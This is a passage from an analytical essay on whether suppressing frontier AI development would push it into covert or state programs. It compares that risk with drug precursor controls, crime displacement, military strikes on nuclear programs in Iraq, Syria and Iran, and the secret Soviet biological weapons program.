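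Bans can also send people back to older products. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* examines deaths in Britain before and after the government outlawed a broad class of new synthetic drugs. Users of the banned stimulants appear to have returned to older drugs, especially cocaine, and cocaine detections in deaths then rose sharply. Many users in Germany also went back to older drugs after a similar law. Both laws seem to have succeeded in the narrow sense of reducing use of the substances they targeted.

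### Cutting off the ingredients

Plans to suppress AI usually target chips, so attempts to control drug ingredients are a closer parallel than bans on the drugs themselves. Methamphetamine makers commonly need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. In 1995 the US government shut down a company that had been diverting such chemicals to illegal producers.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other measures were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

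The shock was large, but producers found other supplies in less than two years. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, show that the effects of some other interventions lasted much longer. They collected 26 studies of 37 attempts to control drug ingredients, and judged 14 of the attempts effective and 23 ineffective. The table gives some of the results.

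| Action | Drug | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on bulk chemicals, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| The same controls | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1–2 years |
| US control of sodium permanganate, 2006 | Cocaine | Price up 100%, purity down 35%, use in the past year down 32% | Little or no recovery when the studies ended, 5–8 years later |
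| Closure of a drug company in Mexico, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Use in the past year in the US down 35% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Even a determined industry can be slow to adapt. The 1989 law restricted potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use in processing, but American production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute, surged only in the early 2000s. The 2006 rule then cut off this substitute as well. According to Giommoni and colleagues, cocaine and heroin makers have few alternative chemicals and cannot easily move their operations, whereas methamphetamine makers can change recipes or relocate.

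These findings are surprisingly strong, and the reviewers ask for more proof. In seven of the 26 studies, there was a high risk that the effects credited to the new rules came from something else that happened at the same time. Every country that uses cocaine gets it from South America, so if American controls on sodium permanganate really disrupted production there, the same disruption should have appeared in drug markets elsewhere, but nobody seems to have checked. The most recent intervention in the review dates from 2010, and chemists have since designed new ingredients to fall outside the regulations.

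Success depended heavily on where in the supply chain a government intervened. Closing a company that was diverting supplies worked both times it was tried, as did five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 controls on retail sales worked. Even the retail controls that worked often achieved little. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that state laws restricting cold medicine sales reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no change in the drug's price or consumption.

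Those laws hit small producers who bought their ingredients from pharmacies, while large producers had other sources. Freylejer and Orr, in a 2023 study that the review includes, calculated that the state laws raised domestic production costs by 114–190%. Near the southern border, imports from Mexico rose from about 60% of supply to 75–85%, which cancelled most of the price rise that users would otherwise have faced. The number of closed laboratories would have looked like success, even though the trade was moving to bigger and more distant suppliers.

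Something similar happened in the Czech Republic, where small-scale cooks had long supplied the methamphetamine market. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found that tighter controls on ingredients reduced neither arrests nor poisonings. They also observed that organised crime and foreign nationals, who could bring in ingredients from countries with looser rules, became more involved. This is about as close as the drug record comes to the feared outcome for AI, because the suppliers became more capable and more criminal while the market did not shrink. But the study covers only one country, and organised groups might have moved in anyway.

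### Chasing the product

Intercepting drugs in transit has worked less well than controlling their ingredients. Between 1996 and 2017, the zone through which traffickers moved cocaine towards the United States grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles, despite a large and expensive American effort to stop them. Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) suspected that the effort itself was causing the spread, and tested the idea with a computer simulation of Central America in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*.

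The simulation contains two trafficking organisations, many local groups that handle shipments, and one agency that tries to intercept them. Each month the agency watches the routes where it expects to catch the most cocaine. The traffickers weigh profit against risk. When fewer groups handle a shipment, each group earns more, but the shipment has to make longer journeys, which are easier to intercept. After heavy losses, an organisation opens new locations. When losses are low, it closes the riskiest locations and concentrates its business in the rest.

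The simulated trade moved south through Central America in roughly the way that US government records show for the early 2000s onwards. It entered new areas through one or two places, then split into many smaller flows as the agency discovered it. Drug researchers call the move into new areas the balloon effect and the splitting the cockroach effect. When Magliocca and colleagues removed the two organisations and left the local groups to decide for themselves, the traffickers largely failed to reach the remote areas where the real trade went, because no one could see the whole network and judge when an expensive detour was worthwhile.

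Giving the agency more capacity increased the volume of cocaine it seized. But above the lowest level, more capacity did not significantly change the value of the seizures, and it did not reduce the number of active locations.

The simulation cannot show whether interception shrinks the trade, because its figure for the total cocaine entering the region comes from official estimates and rises over time regardless of what the agency does. It is also unsurprising that the traffickers spread out after heavy losses, since the model's rules make them do so, though the match with real data gives those rules some support. The result on value depends on the agency's goal of seizing volume. Cocaine is cheapest early in its journey, so traffickers can afford to lose large loads there. An agency with a different target might do better. An inspectorate that judged its success by the number of smuggled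 AI chips it seized could likewise miss the program it most wanted to stop, if that program was receiving few chips through well-protected routes.

### When offenders give up

Drug trafficking is unusually persistent, and displacement looks much less inevitable for other crimes. The criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks, fences and lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, they found 102 evaluations, containing 574 observations, that allowed some check on whether crime had moved elsewhere.

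Crime was displaced in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. Where crime did move, the amount displaced was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

These percentages are rough. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or with a wider benefit, which is a loose standard, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the figures only as a general guide. An evaluation can also miss a burglar who moves to a town nobody is studying. Even so, most of this evidence contradicts the assumption that suppressed activity always reappears elsewhere.

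The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) explains that many offenders want an easy target and will give up if they lose it. A large share of crime depends on a particular place, such as an industrial estate that empties after closing time. Fencing off the estate removes an opportunity the offender may not find elsewhere nearby.

AI developers differ in the same way. If a government banned the training of large models, most start-ups that do it because investors will pay for it would probably sell other software instead, as a thief who tries unlocked car doors may go home when he finds them locked. A state that believes its survival depends on advanced AI is closer to the cocaine trafficker, and will pay to get around the ban. The developers that survived enforcement would therefore tend to be more committed as well as more secretive, and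 the same government agencies might be both.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The supply of advanced chips is far more concentrated than the supply of most drug ingredients. Shostack, in *It's hard to change a market*, quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attributed the success of the 1995 action to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted that it would work as well for drugs with more scattered sources. About ten plants make or package the most advanced AI chips, and a rival cannot replace one in four months, as a drug producer might replace a chemical wholesaler. In this respect, displacement would probably be harder for frontier AI than the drug record suggests.

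If a ban closed the five leading labs, there would also be no mass of hobbyists able to replace them. Amateurs could make moonshine, and methamphetamine cooks could work with supplies from a pharmacy, but training a frontier model takes billions of dollars of equipment and people with rare experience. The labs' successors would probably be a few large organisations, mostly states or state-backed companies, so the Czech outcome is more relevant than the speakeasy.

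Small developers do exist below the frontier, where people download and adapt open-weight models. A government that suppressed them might close hundreds of projects and barely affect frontier development, just as laws restricting cold medicine closed small laboratories without changing the price of methamphetamine.

Chips also last for years, whereas a drug maker uses up ingredients with every batch and soon has to stop production if the supply is cut off. An embargo on chips would limit a covert program's growth, but the program could keep running the chips it already had. The quantity that escapes control would therefore matter more for chips than it does for chemicals.

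Knowledge differs even more from contraband. Unlike a trafficker who loses a shipment of cocaine, a developer that loses a computer may still have copies of its models and methods elsewhere. It can also use better methods to make up for missing chips.

The iron law may have a counterpart in AI. If inspectors search for large clusters of chips, developers who want to avoid detection have a reason to find methods that need fewer chips. But commercial developers already spend more than half their money on compute, so they have a strong reason to economise on it anyway. The ordinary profit motive may explain most of the shift to such methods, as Humphreys argued about drugs. A ban that closed the big labs might even slow the search for efficient methods, since those labs run many of the experiments that lead to them.

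A covert AI program also differs from a drug dealer in that it can do without customers. A dealer's buyers expose him to the police, but their money pays for the next shipment. A program without buyers is easier to hide but has no revenue, and the kind of demand that moved from beer to whiskey under Prohibition would not automatically finance it. Someone would have to fund years of work with nothing to sell, and few organisations except governments could. Secret nuclear programs are a better guide than prohibition to how a government behaves in that position.

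The harm from alcohol and drugs also falls roughly in proportion to the amount that people consume. If Prohibition kept drinking a third below its old level, it helped public health even if plenty of whiskey remained. But a single surviving AI project could be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the example of the ten projects, the expected number of secretive ones fell by 30%, but there was still a 97% chance that at least one of the three survived. The drop in their number would therefore be a poor measure of how much safer the world had become, unless the campaign also left the survivors with too few chips or too little skill to finish.

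## Judging the target's response, from attacks on nuclear programs

Governments have bombed and sabotaged one another's nuclear programs since the Second World War, and these attacks are the closest precedent for a strike on a state's AI program. After such an attack, the target can give up, rebuild in the open or continue in secret. If it continues, it can put in more effort than before or less, whether or not it hides the work. After some acts of sabotage, for example, Iran enriched more uranium in full view of inspectors.

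A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country's choice between them affects how easily its program can hide after an attack. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas rapidly, can raise that share to about 90%, the usual level for weapons. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and chemists then extract it. A reactor is large and hard to conceal, whereas a centrifuge plant can fit inside a tunnel.

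Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check their declared sites and materials. These checks are called safeguards.

### Iraq's reactor at Osirak

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, dates Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons to 1971, two years after it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France agreed instead to sell it a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium, and the site became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

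Israel tried sabotage before bombing, but the sabotage did not stop Iraq's nuclear project. In April 1979, Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant that damaged the reactor cores awaiting shipment to Iraq, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make varied widely. Reiter collects several, all of which assume that inspectors noticed nothing. The last column divides 5 kg by the yearly figure, except in the final row. Only the most sophisticated bomb designs work with as little as 5 kg, so Iraq would probably have needed more.

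| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | Not given | 10–30 years |

Iraq would also have had to avoid being caught. French technicians were always at the reactor and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors came every two to four weeks. To obtain plutonium for one weapon, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, falsify the operating records, and explain why the reactor was using so much fuel. France supplied that fuel and could have stopped deliveries.

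Critics of the safeguards thought Iraq could have found excuses to keep inspectors away. It had already done so in 1980. After Iranian aircraft bombed the site, Iraq barred the IAEA for a few months, claiming that the building was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of the two reactors at Osirak in less than two minutes, before it started operating. France never rebuilt it, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

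### The secret program that followed

In September 1981, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom the government had imprisoned in 1979. According to Reiter, Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and would build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the NPT. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was a ruin, while weapons work continued at sites they did not know about. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure quick to repair.

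Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are uncertain. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose credibility is disputed, gave the same ones on American television in 2003. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar". The figures are also undated, so some of the growth may belong to the crash effort that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990.

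Progress was slow despite the money. Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium and settled mainly on centrifuges. By August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 of them. Jafar estimated that the plant would have been ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, expected enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year from 1997. Iraq's scientists also hadn't finished designing a weapon. Among other things, they still had to shape the explosives that compress the core and make the device small enough for a missile.

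The 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. American planners did not know about most of the secret sites, so bombing missed much of the program. UN inspectors found the sites after the war and dismantled them.

### Whether the strike bought time

Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, thinks the 1981 strike delayed Iraq's nuclear program for long enough. Reiter quotes him as saying that it kept Saddam from having a nuclear weapon during the Iran–Iraq War or the Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections kept him from ever getting one. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult.

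Reiter replies that the reactor would not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991 either. He thinks technicians would have noticed any diversion of plutonium and France would have cut off the fuel. Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times as much as even Israel estimated. Iraq would also have had the same problems with weapon design whichever material it used. Reiter therefore concludes that the strike did not substantially delay the program and may have accelerated it.

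In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed judgment. She found that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet after ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Reiter, however, thinks Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. His source is Hamza's memoir, so Braut-Hegghammer's account of the period before the strike seems more reliable.

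Much of the disagreement is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The more one trusts safeguards to have stopped Iraq from cheating there, the worse the strike looks. Suppose secret enrichment takes 13 years, from 1981 to Jafar's estimate of 1994, and consider two cases with invented dates. If Iraq would otherwise have tried to cheat at Osirak, failed, and turned to secret enrichment in 1985, it would have had material for a bomb in 1998, so the strike brought that date forward by four years. If it would have cheated successfully and had enough plutonium by 1990, the strike delayed it by four years.

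Pollack's argument also depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait nine years after the strike, which Israel could not have foreseen and which started a war that ended his nuclear program. Had he not invaded, Iraq might have had several bombs by the late 1990s, from plants that no inspector had visited. A delay helps only if something deals with the underlying problem in the meantime, and the same would be true if bombing data centers delayed AI development by a few years.

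If Braut-Hegghammer is right that no weapons program existed before the strike, Iraq is a warning against attacking AI programs in particular. Private companies do most frontier AI development, and their aim is to sell products. A government that destroyed a rival's commercial data centers might persuade the rival's leaders to start a military program they had not thought necessary.

Reiter says that North Korea and Iran, not just Iraq, learned from the strike on Osirak to disperse and conceal their nuclear facilities. A strike on one country's data centers could likewise lead other countries to hide theirs.

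### Syria after 2007

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American officials said it was a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very probably been a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the rubble and put up another building on the site. It let inspectors visit once, in 2008. Syria is not known to have built a comparable facility since the attack.

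Syria may have given up because it had depended heavily on outsiders. North Korea had supplied the reactor's design and much of the expertise, and Syria had no large group of its own nuclear scientists to carry on the work. The reactor had also been secret from the start, so Syria could not complain about losing it without admitting to a breach of the NPT, which may have made it easier to do nothing.

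Syria's case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its civil war began four years after the strike on al-Kibar, and the government soon had more urgent uses for its money and lost control of the area. Four years after the Osirak strike, outsiders had not found Iraq's new program either. Bashar al-Assad's regime fell in December 2024, and the next government let inspectors visit sites with suspected links to the reactor. The inspectors reported traces of uranium at one site but no rebuilt program.

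### Stuxnet and later sabotage at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that broke some of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that Albright founded, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed. Some American officials told reporters that it had delayed the program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), noting that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while Stuxnet was supposedly doing its damage. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because Iran replaced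 the broken machines and installed more. The program might have grown even faster without the worm.

Iran could recover from Stuxnet without hiding its enrichment work. It kept operating a declared plant, where IAEA inspectors kept counting the centrifuges, and their counts make it possible to debate the attack's effect in detail. Stuxnet was also deniable, so Iran's leaders could treat the breakdowns as a technical problem.

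Iran responded differently to later sabotage. In July 2020, a fire broke out in a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers sabotage the likely cause. Iran's nuclear chief said his agency would build a larger, more modern hall inside a nearby mountain, and construction began that year. In April 2021, two days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time. Iran was also negotiating with the United States, and higher enrichment gave it more to bargain with. But the enrichment was an open response to sabotage, and it brought the program closer to a bomb.

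### Attacks across many countries

People usually discuss Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet because they are well known, so a more complete list is a useful check. *Targeting Nuclear Weapons Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, lists the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered it. It uses statistical models to compare these pairs of states with others. An attack was more likely when the two states had fought before, when the one with the program was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests were very different.

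These findings explain which countries are attacked, not how they respond, but they show why comparing attacked programs with others could mislead. Suppose that 80% of hostile autocracies and 30% of other states continue their nuclear programs whether or not they are attacked. If hostile autocracies make up 90% of the attacked countries and 20% of the rest, then 75% of attacked countries will continue, against 40% of the others. An observer might conclude that bombing makes governments more determined, even though it has no effect in this invented example.

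In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether each past attack had delayed the target in getting a bomb. They concluded that some had, usually modestly. There are few attacks to study, and several took place during the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, when each side bombed the other's reactors. Results from so few governments are a poor guide to how a different one would behave, especially one as powerful as the United States or China.

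### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to establish how far the attack set back the country's nuclear program. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, lists the US government's estimates, all made within about two weeks of the attack. President Trump said the setback was decades, while a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put it at a few months and the Pentagon's spokesman later said one to two years.

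Besides the plants, Iran's program included a stockpile of enriched uranium. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that when the strikes began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Associated Press that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

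Uranium enriched to 60% has already been through more than nine tenths of the processing needed to reach 90%, so Iran could finish enriching its stockpile with far fewer centrifuges than it has lost. The stockpile resembles the saved weights of a trained AI model in that both can outlast the machines that produced them.

### How the inspectors lost track

Inspectors track nuclear material by measuring it, sealing its containers, filming storage areas and returning regularly to check. This gives them continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and what its owner does with it. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month. If the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure everything again, and work out from the owner's records what happened in between.

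The IAEA's continuous record of Iran's enriched uranium ended on the first day of the strikes, when it stopped its inspections. By the end of June, it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran suspended cooperation by law, but inspectors began returning to undamaged sites in late August. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) records that they had by then visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, all except a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had visited none of the bombed facilities.

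The United States and Israel attacked again the next day. Inspections stopped once more, and by June the IAEA had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Before the second campaign, inspectors could confirm that two facilities in Tehran were not extracting plutonium from used fuel, but in June the IAEA could no longer do so.

Bombing caused only part of the damage to inspection. Iran's government was already restricting inspectors for political reasons, and the strikes gave it a much stronger reason to do so. In February 2021, Iran ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops and their broader rights to visit undeclared locations. On 12 June 2025, the day before the strikes, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. In November 2025, after the strikes, Iran cancelled a new agreement on access on the same day that the board passed a resolution demanding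 more information.

### The Isfahan plant and the latest reports

The IAEA's greatest worry in its November 2026 report was the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which no inspector has ever seen. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan that the attackers also bombed. Grossi said in March that his agency believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in the same tunnels.

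Iran told the IAEA about the unlocated enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started, so the strikes cannot have caused Iran to build it, and it is not evidence of displacement. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June but had to cancel because of the bombing. If the attack had come a week later, they might have known where the plant was.

Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives Iran's explanation for keeping inspectors out. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president keeps threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complains about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stresses that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Western governments consider this stonewalling. Murphy reports that four of them said in a joint statement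 on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented a visit.

Iran's explanation is self-serving, but its fear is reasonable. An inspector's record of where a country keeps its uranium would help an air force choose targets, so a government that has been bombed twice has reason to withhold that record, whether or not it is working on a bomb. For the same reason, a state that feared an attack on its data centers might refuse to tell inspectors where its chips were.

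The strikes have therefore made Iran's refusal much less informative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Iran is running a covert weapons program, and a 95% chance that a government with such a program would refuse inspection. In peacetime, a government without one might refuse only 10% of the time, so a refusal would raise the observer's estimate from 30% to about 80%. If fear of further strikes leads even a government with nothing to hide to refuse 80% of the time, the same refusal raises the estimate only to about 34%. These percentages are invented, but the fall does not depend on their exact values. Losing sight of the uranium is dangerous because a bomb program could now go unnoticed, but it does not prove that one exists.

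### What Iran appears to be doing

American intelligence found little sign of rebuilding between the two campaigns. In written testimony in March 2026, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. Al-Monitor's *Gabbard no sign Iran was rebuilding nuclear program after June strikes* (2026) reports, however, that she told senators at the hearing that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to restore the program. The statements are compatible if "recover" meant clearing up and repairing, but neither describes a rush to rebuild like the one that followed the Osirak strike. However, that rush was invisible from outside, and the second campaign began only eight months after the first ended.

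Most of the public evidence of activity comes from Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran has been tunnelling since the fire at Natanz. Construction sped up after June 2025. In September 2026, CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. The continuing construction and the lack of tighter security inside the site suggested that Iran could not yet enrich uranium there.

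The site is visible in satellite pictures that anyone can buy, but Iran is hiding what the tunnels are for and protecting them with rock. According to Croucher, the halls are at least 100 metres down, while America's heaviest bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres. Bombers could collapse the entrances, but Iran would probably start digging them out almost at once. CSIS considers bombing the country every few months unsustainable.

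Iran's intentions may also have changed. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), written in the war's seventh month, suggested that Iran's case for building a weapon might be growing. That is plausible for a government that had enriched uranium to 60% without building a bomb and was attacked anyway. But this is an inference from motive, and no public evidence shows that Iran has decided to build a weapon. Iran says it remains committed to resuming inspections when conditions allow.

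### What seems to separate the cases

The table compares four attacks. They are too few to show which condition mattered most, particularly as two of them involve the same country.

| Attack | Commitment beforehand | Regime afterwards | Outside suppliers | Inspection afterwards | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | Survived | France did not rebuild; others sold enrichment equipment | Declared sites only | Much larger secret program, no bomb by 1991 |
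| Syria, 2007 | Enough to build a secret reactor | Survived until 2024, with civil war from 2011 | No known replacement for North Korea | One visit to the site | No known rebuilding |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Large declared enrichment program | Survived | Made most of its own centrifuges | Continued | Expanded openly |
| Iran, since 2025 | Had enriched to 60% | Survived the killing of its supreme leader | Made most of its own centrifuges | None at the bombed sites | Unclear |

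A target's commitment before an attack matters, but the attack can change it. Syria had wanted a reactor enough to build one in secret, but apparently gave up after it was bombed. Iraq's commitment was weaker or less organised before the 1981 attack than after it. A government deciding whether to attack can estimate how much its target wants the technology now more easily than it can predict how much the target will want it after being bombed.

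A regime that survives an attack can act on what it learned. The strikes of 28 February 2026 killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other top officials, yet Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* reports that Gabbard judged that Iran's leadership was still intact. Iraq's program ended only after a lost war forced Saddam to admit inspectors with far greater powers. No state could expect to impose such terms on the United States or China, so an attack on either country's AI program would leave a government able to respond.

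Outside suppliers seem to explain more of the difference between Iraq and Syria. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak closed one route to a bomb, but Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Syria had no known substitute for North Korea. Iran makes most of its own centrifuges, so foreign governments have less to cut off. An attacked AI program would resemble Syria's if it relied on imported chips and the exporters stopped selling, and Iran's if it could make good chips at home. In either case, any country worth attacking over AI would have plenty of its own engineers, as Iran has plenty of its own scientists.

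Continued inspection gave outsiders the best view of what the target was doing, but only where inspectors were allowed to look. After Stuxnet, inspectors could count the replacement centrifuges. In Iraq, they kept checking the declared sites and missed the secret ones, so their presence was falsely reassuring. After June 2025, they could check neither the bombed sites nor the uranium.

Nobody inspects frontier AI projects in this way today. Foreign governments learn about them from spies, satellite images, company publications, products that outsiders can test, and engineers who talk and change jobs. A government that took over its AI industry after an attack could stop the publications and product releases in a day. The attacker would then have to decide whether to strike again with less information than it had the first time.

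## Judging whether covert programs are less careful

The belief that hidden programs take fewer precautions is the part of the backfire argument that people most often assume without evidence. Secrecy, military control and recklessness are separate traits, and a program can have any of them without the others, though people tend to picture all three together in a secret military laboratory whose staff run terrible risks. Only recklessness makes a program more dangerous by definition, so secrecy and military control matter here to the extent that they lead to recklessness.

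Secrecy shuts out people who might notice a mistake. Outside experts cannot review the work, other laboratories never hear about its failures, and an employee with doubts cannot take those doubts to a journalist or a rival firm. But secrecy also means that fewer people can handle or steal something dangerous, and a program that nobody knows about faces no pressure from customers to release its next product quickly.

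A program under military control aims to beat an enemy, so delay can seem more dangerous than skipping a test, and people used to following orders may not object. But armed forces are good at making people follow tedious procedures, and their budgets do not depend on launching a product before a competitor does.

Recklessness has no such offsetting benefit, except that a reckless program may cause its own failure before it gets very far. Open, commercial organisations are sometimes reckless too, so the question is whether covert programs are more reckless.

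### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet biological weapons program looks like the best evidence that covert programs are less careful. It was a secret military program that broke international law and killed dozens of people in one accident. But it began long before any treaty banned possessing such weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the program's start to a secret decree of 1928. Five years later, the security police set up a laboratory in a former monastery, where the staff lived in the monks' cells and needed special permission to leave.

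In 1937, the deputy director of a Soviet weapons institute travelled to Moscow to report on a vaccine, unaware that he had infected himself with plague. He infected two other people, and all three died. His was the first known death of a Soviet weapons scientist from a germ under study. The government moved the institute to an island in a lake.

By the late 1960s, the program was achieving so little that military commanders considered closing it, according to a scientist who later worked in it. Two men did most to revive it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, argued that the new techniques of genetic engineering could produce deadlier germs. Several former weapons scientists thought he wanted influence and research money and had no personal interest in the weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the program for years, was its main advocate within the General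 Staff.

The Soviet government decided on a large expansion of its biological weapons program sometime between 1969 and 1971. In November 1969, the United States had announced the end of its program, and Britain was proposing a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then changed its position and negotiated the final wording with the Americans. The Soviet Union had already chosen to break the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed it in April 1972.

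Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation founded in 1974 that came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its work included engineering bacteria to resist antibiotics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities in the wider program, plus nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and civilian ministries. Foreign governments learned the program's full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

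None of this growth was displacement, because nobody had attacked the Soviet program and the decision to expand it came before the ban. But there was a selection effect, because the United States publicly gave up its weapons and kept its word, leaving weapons development to a more secretive government.

The ban also made the Soviet program more secret. Zilinskas writes that officials classified it more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Very few people had clearance, and he thinks only a few members of the General Staff knew of the program, so hardly anyone could ask whether the weapons were useful or the plants were safe.

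Under those conditions, false beliefs were hard to correct. The KGB told scientists in the program that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. When Soviet officials toured a former American weapons site in 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the program by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who think Soviet officials increased production of anthrax weapons because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so.

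### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

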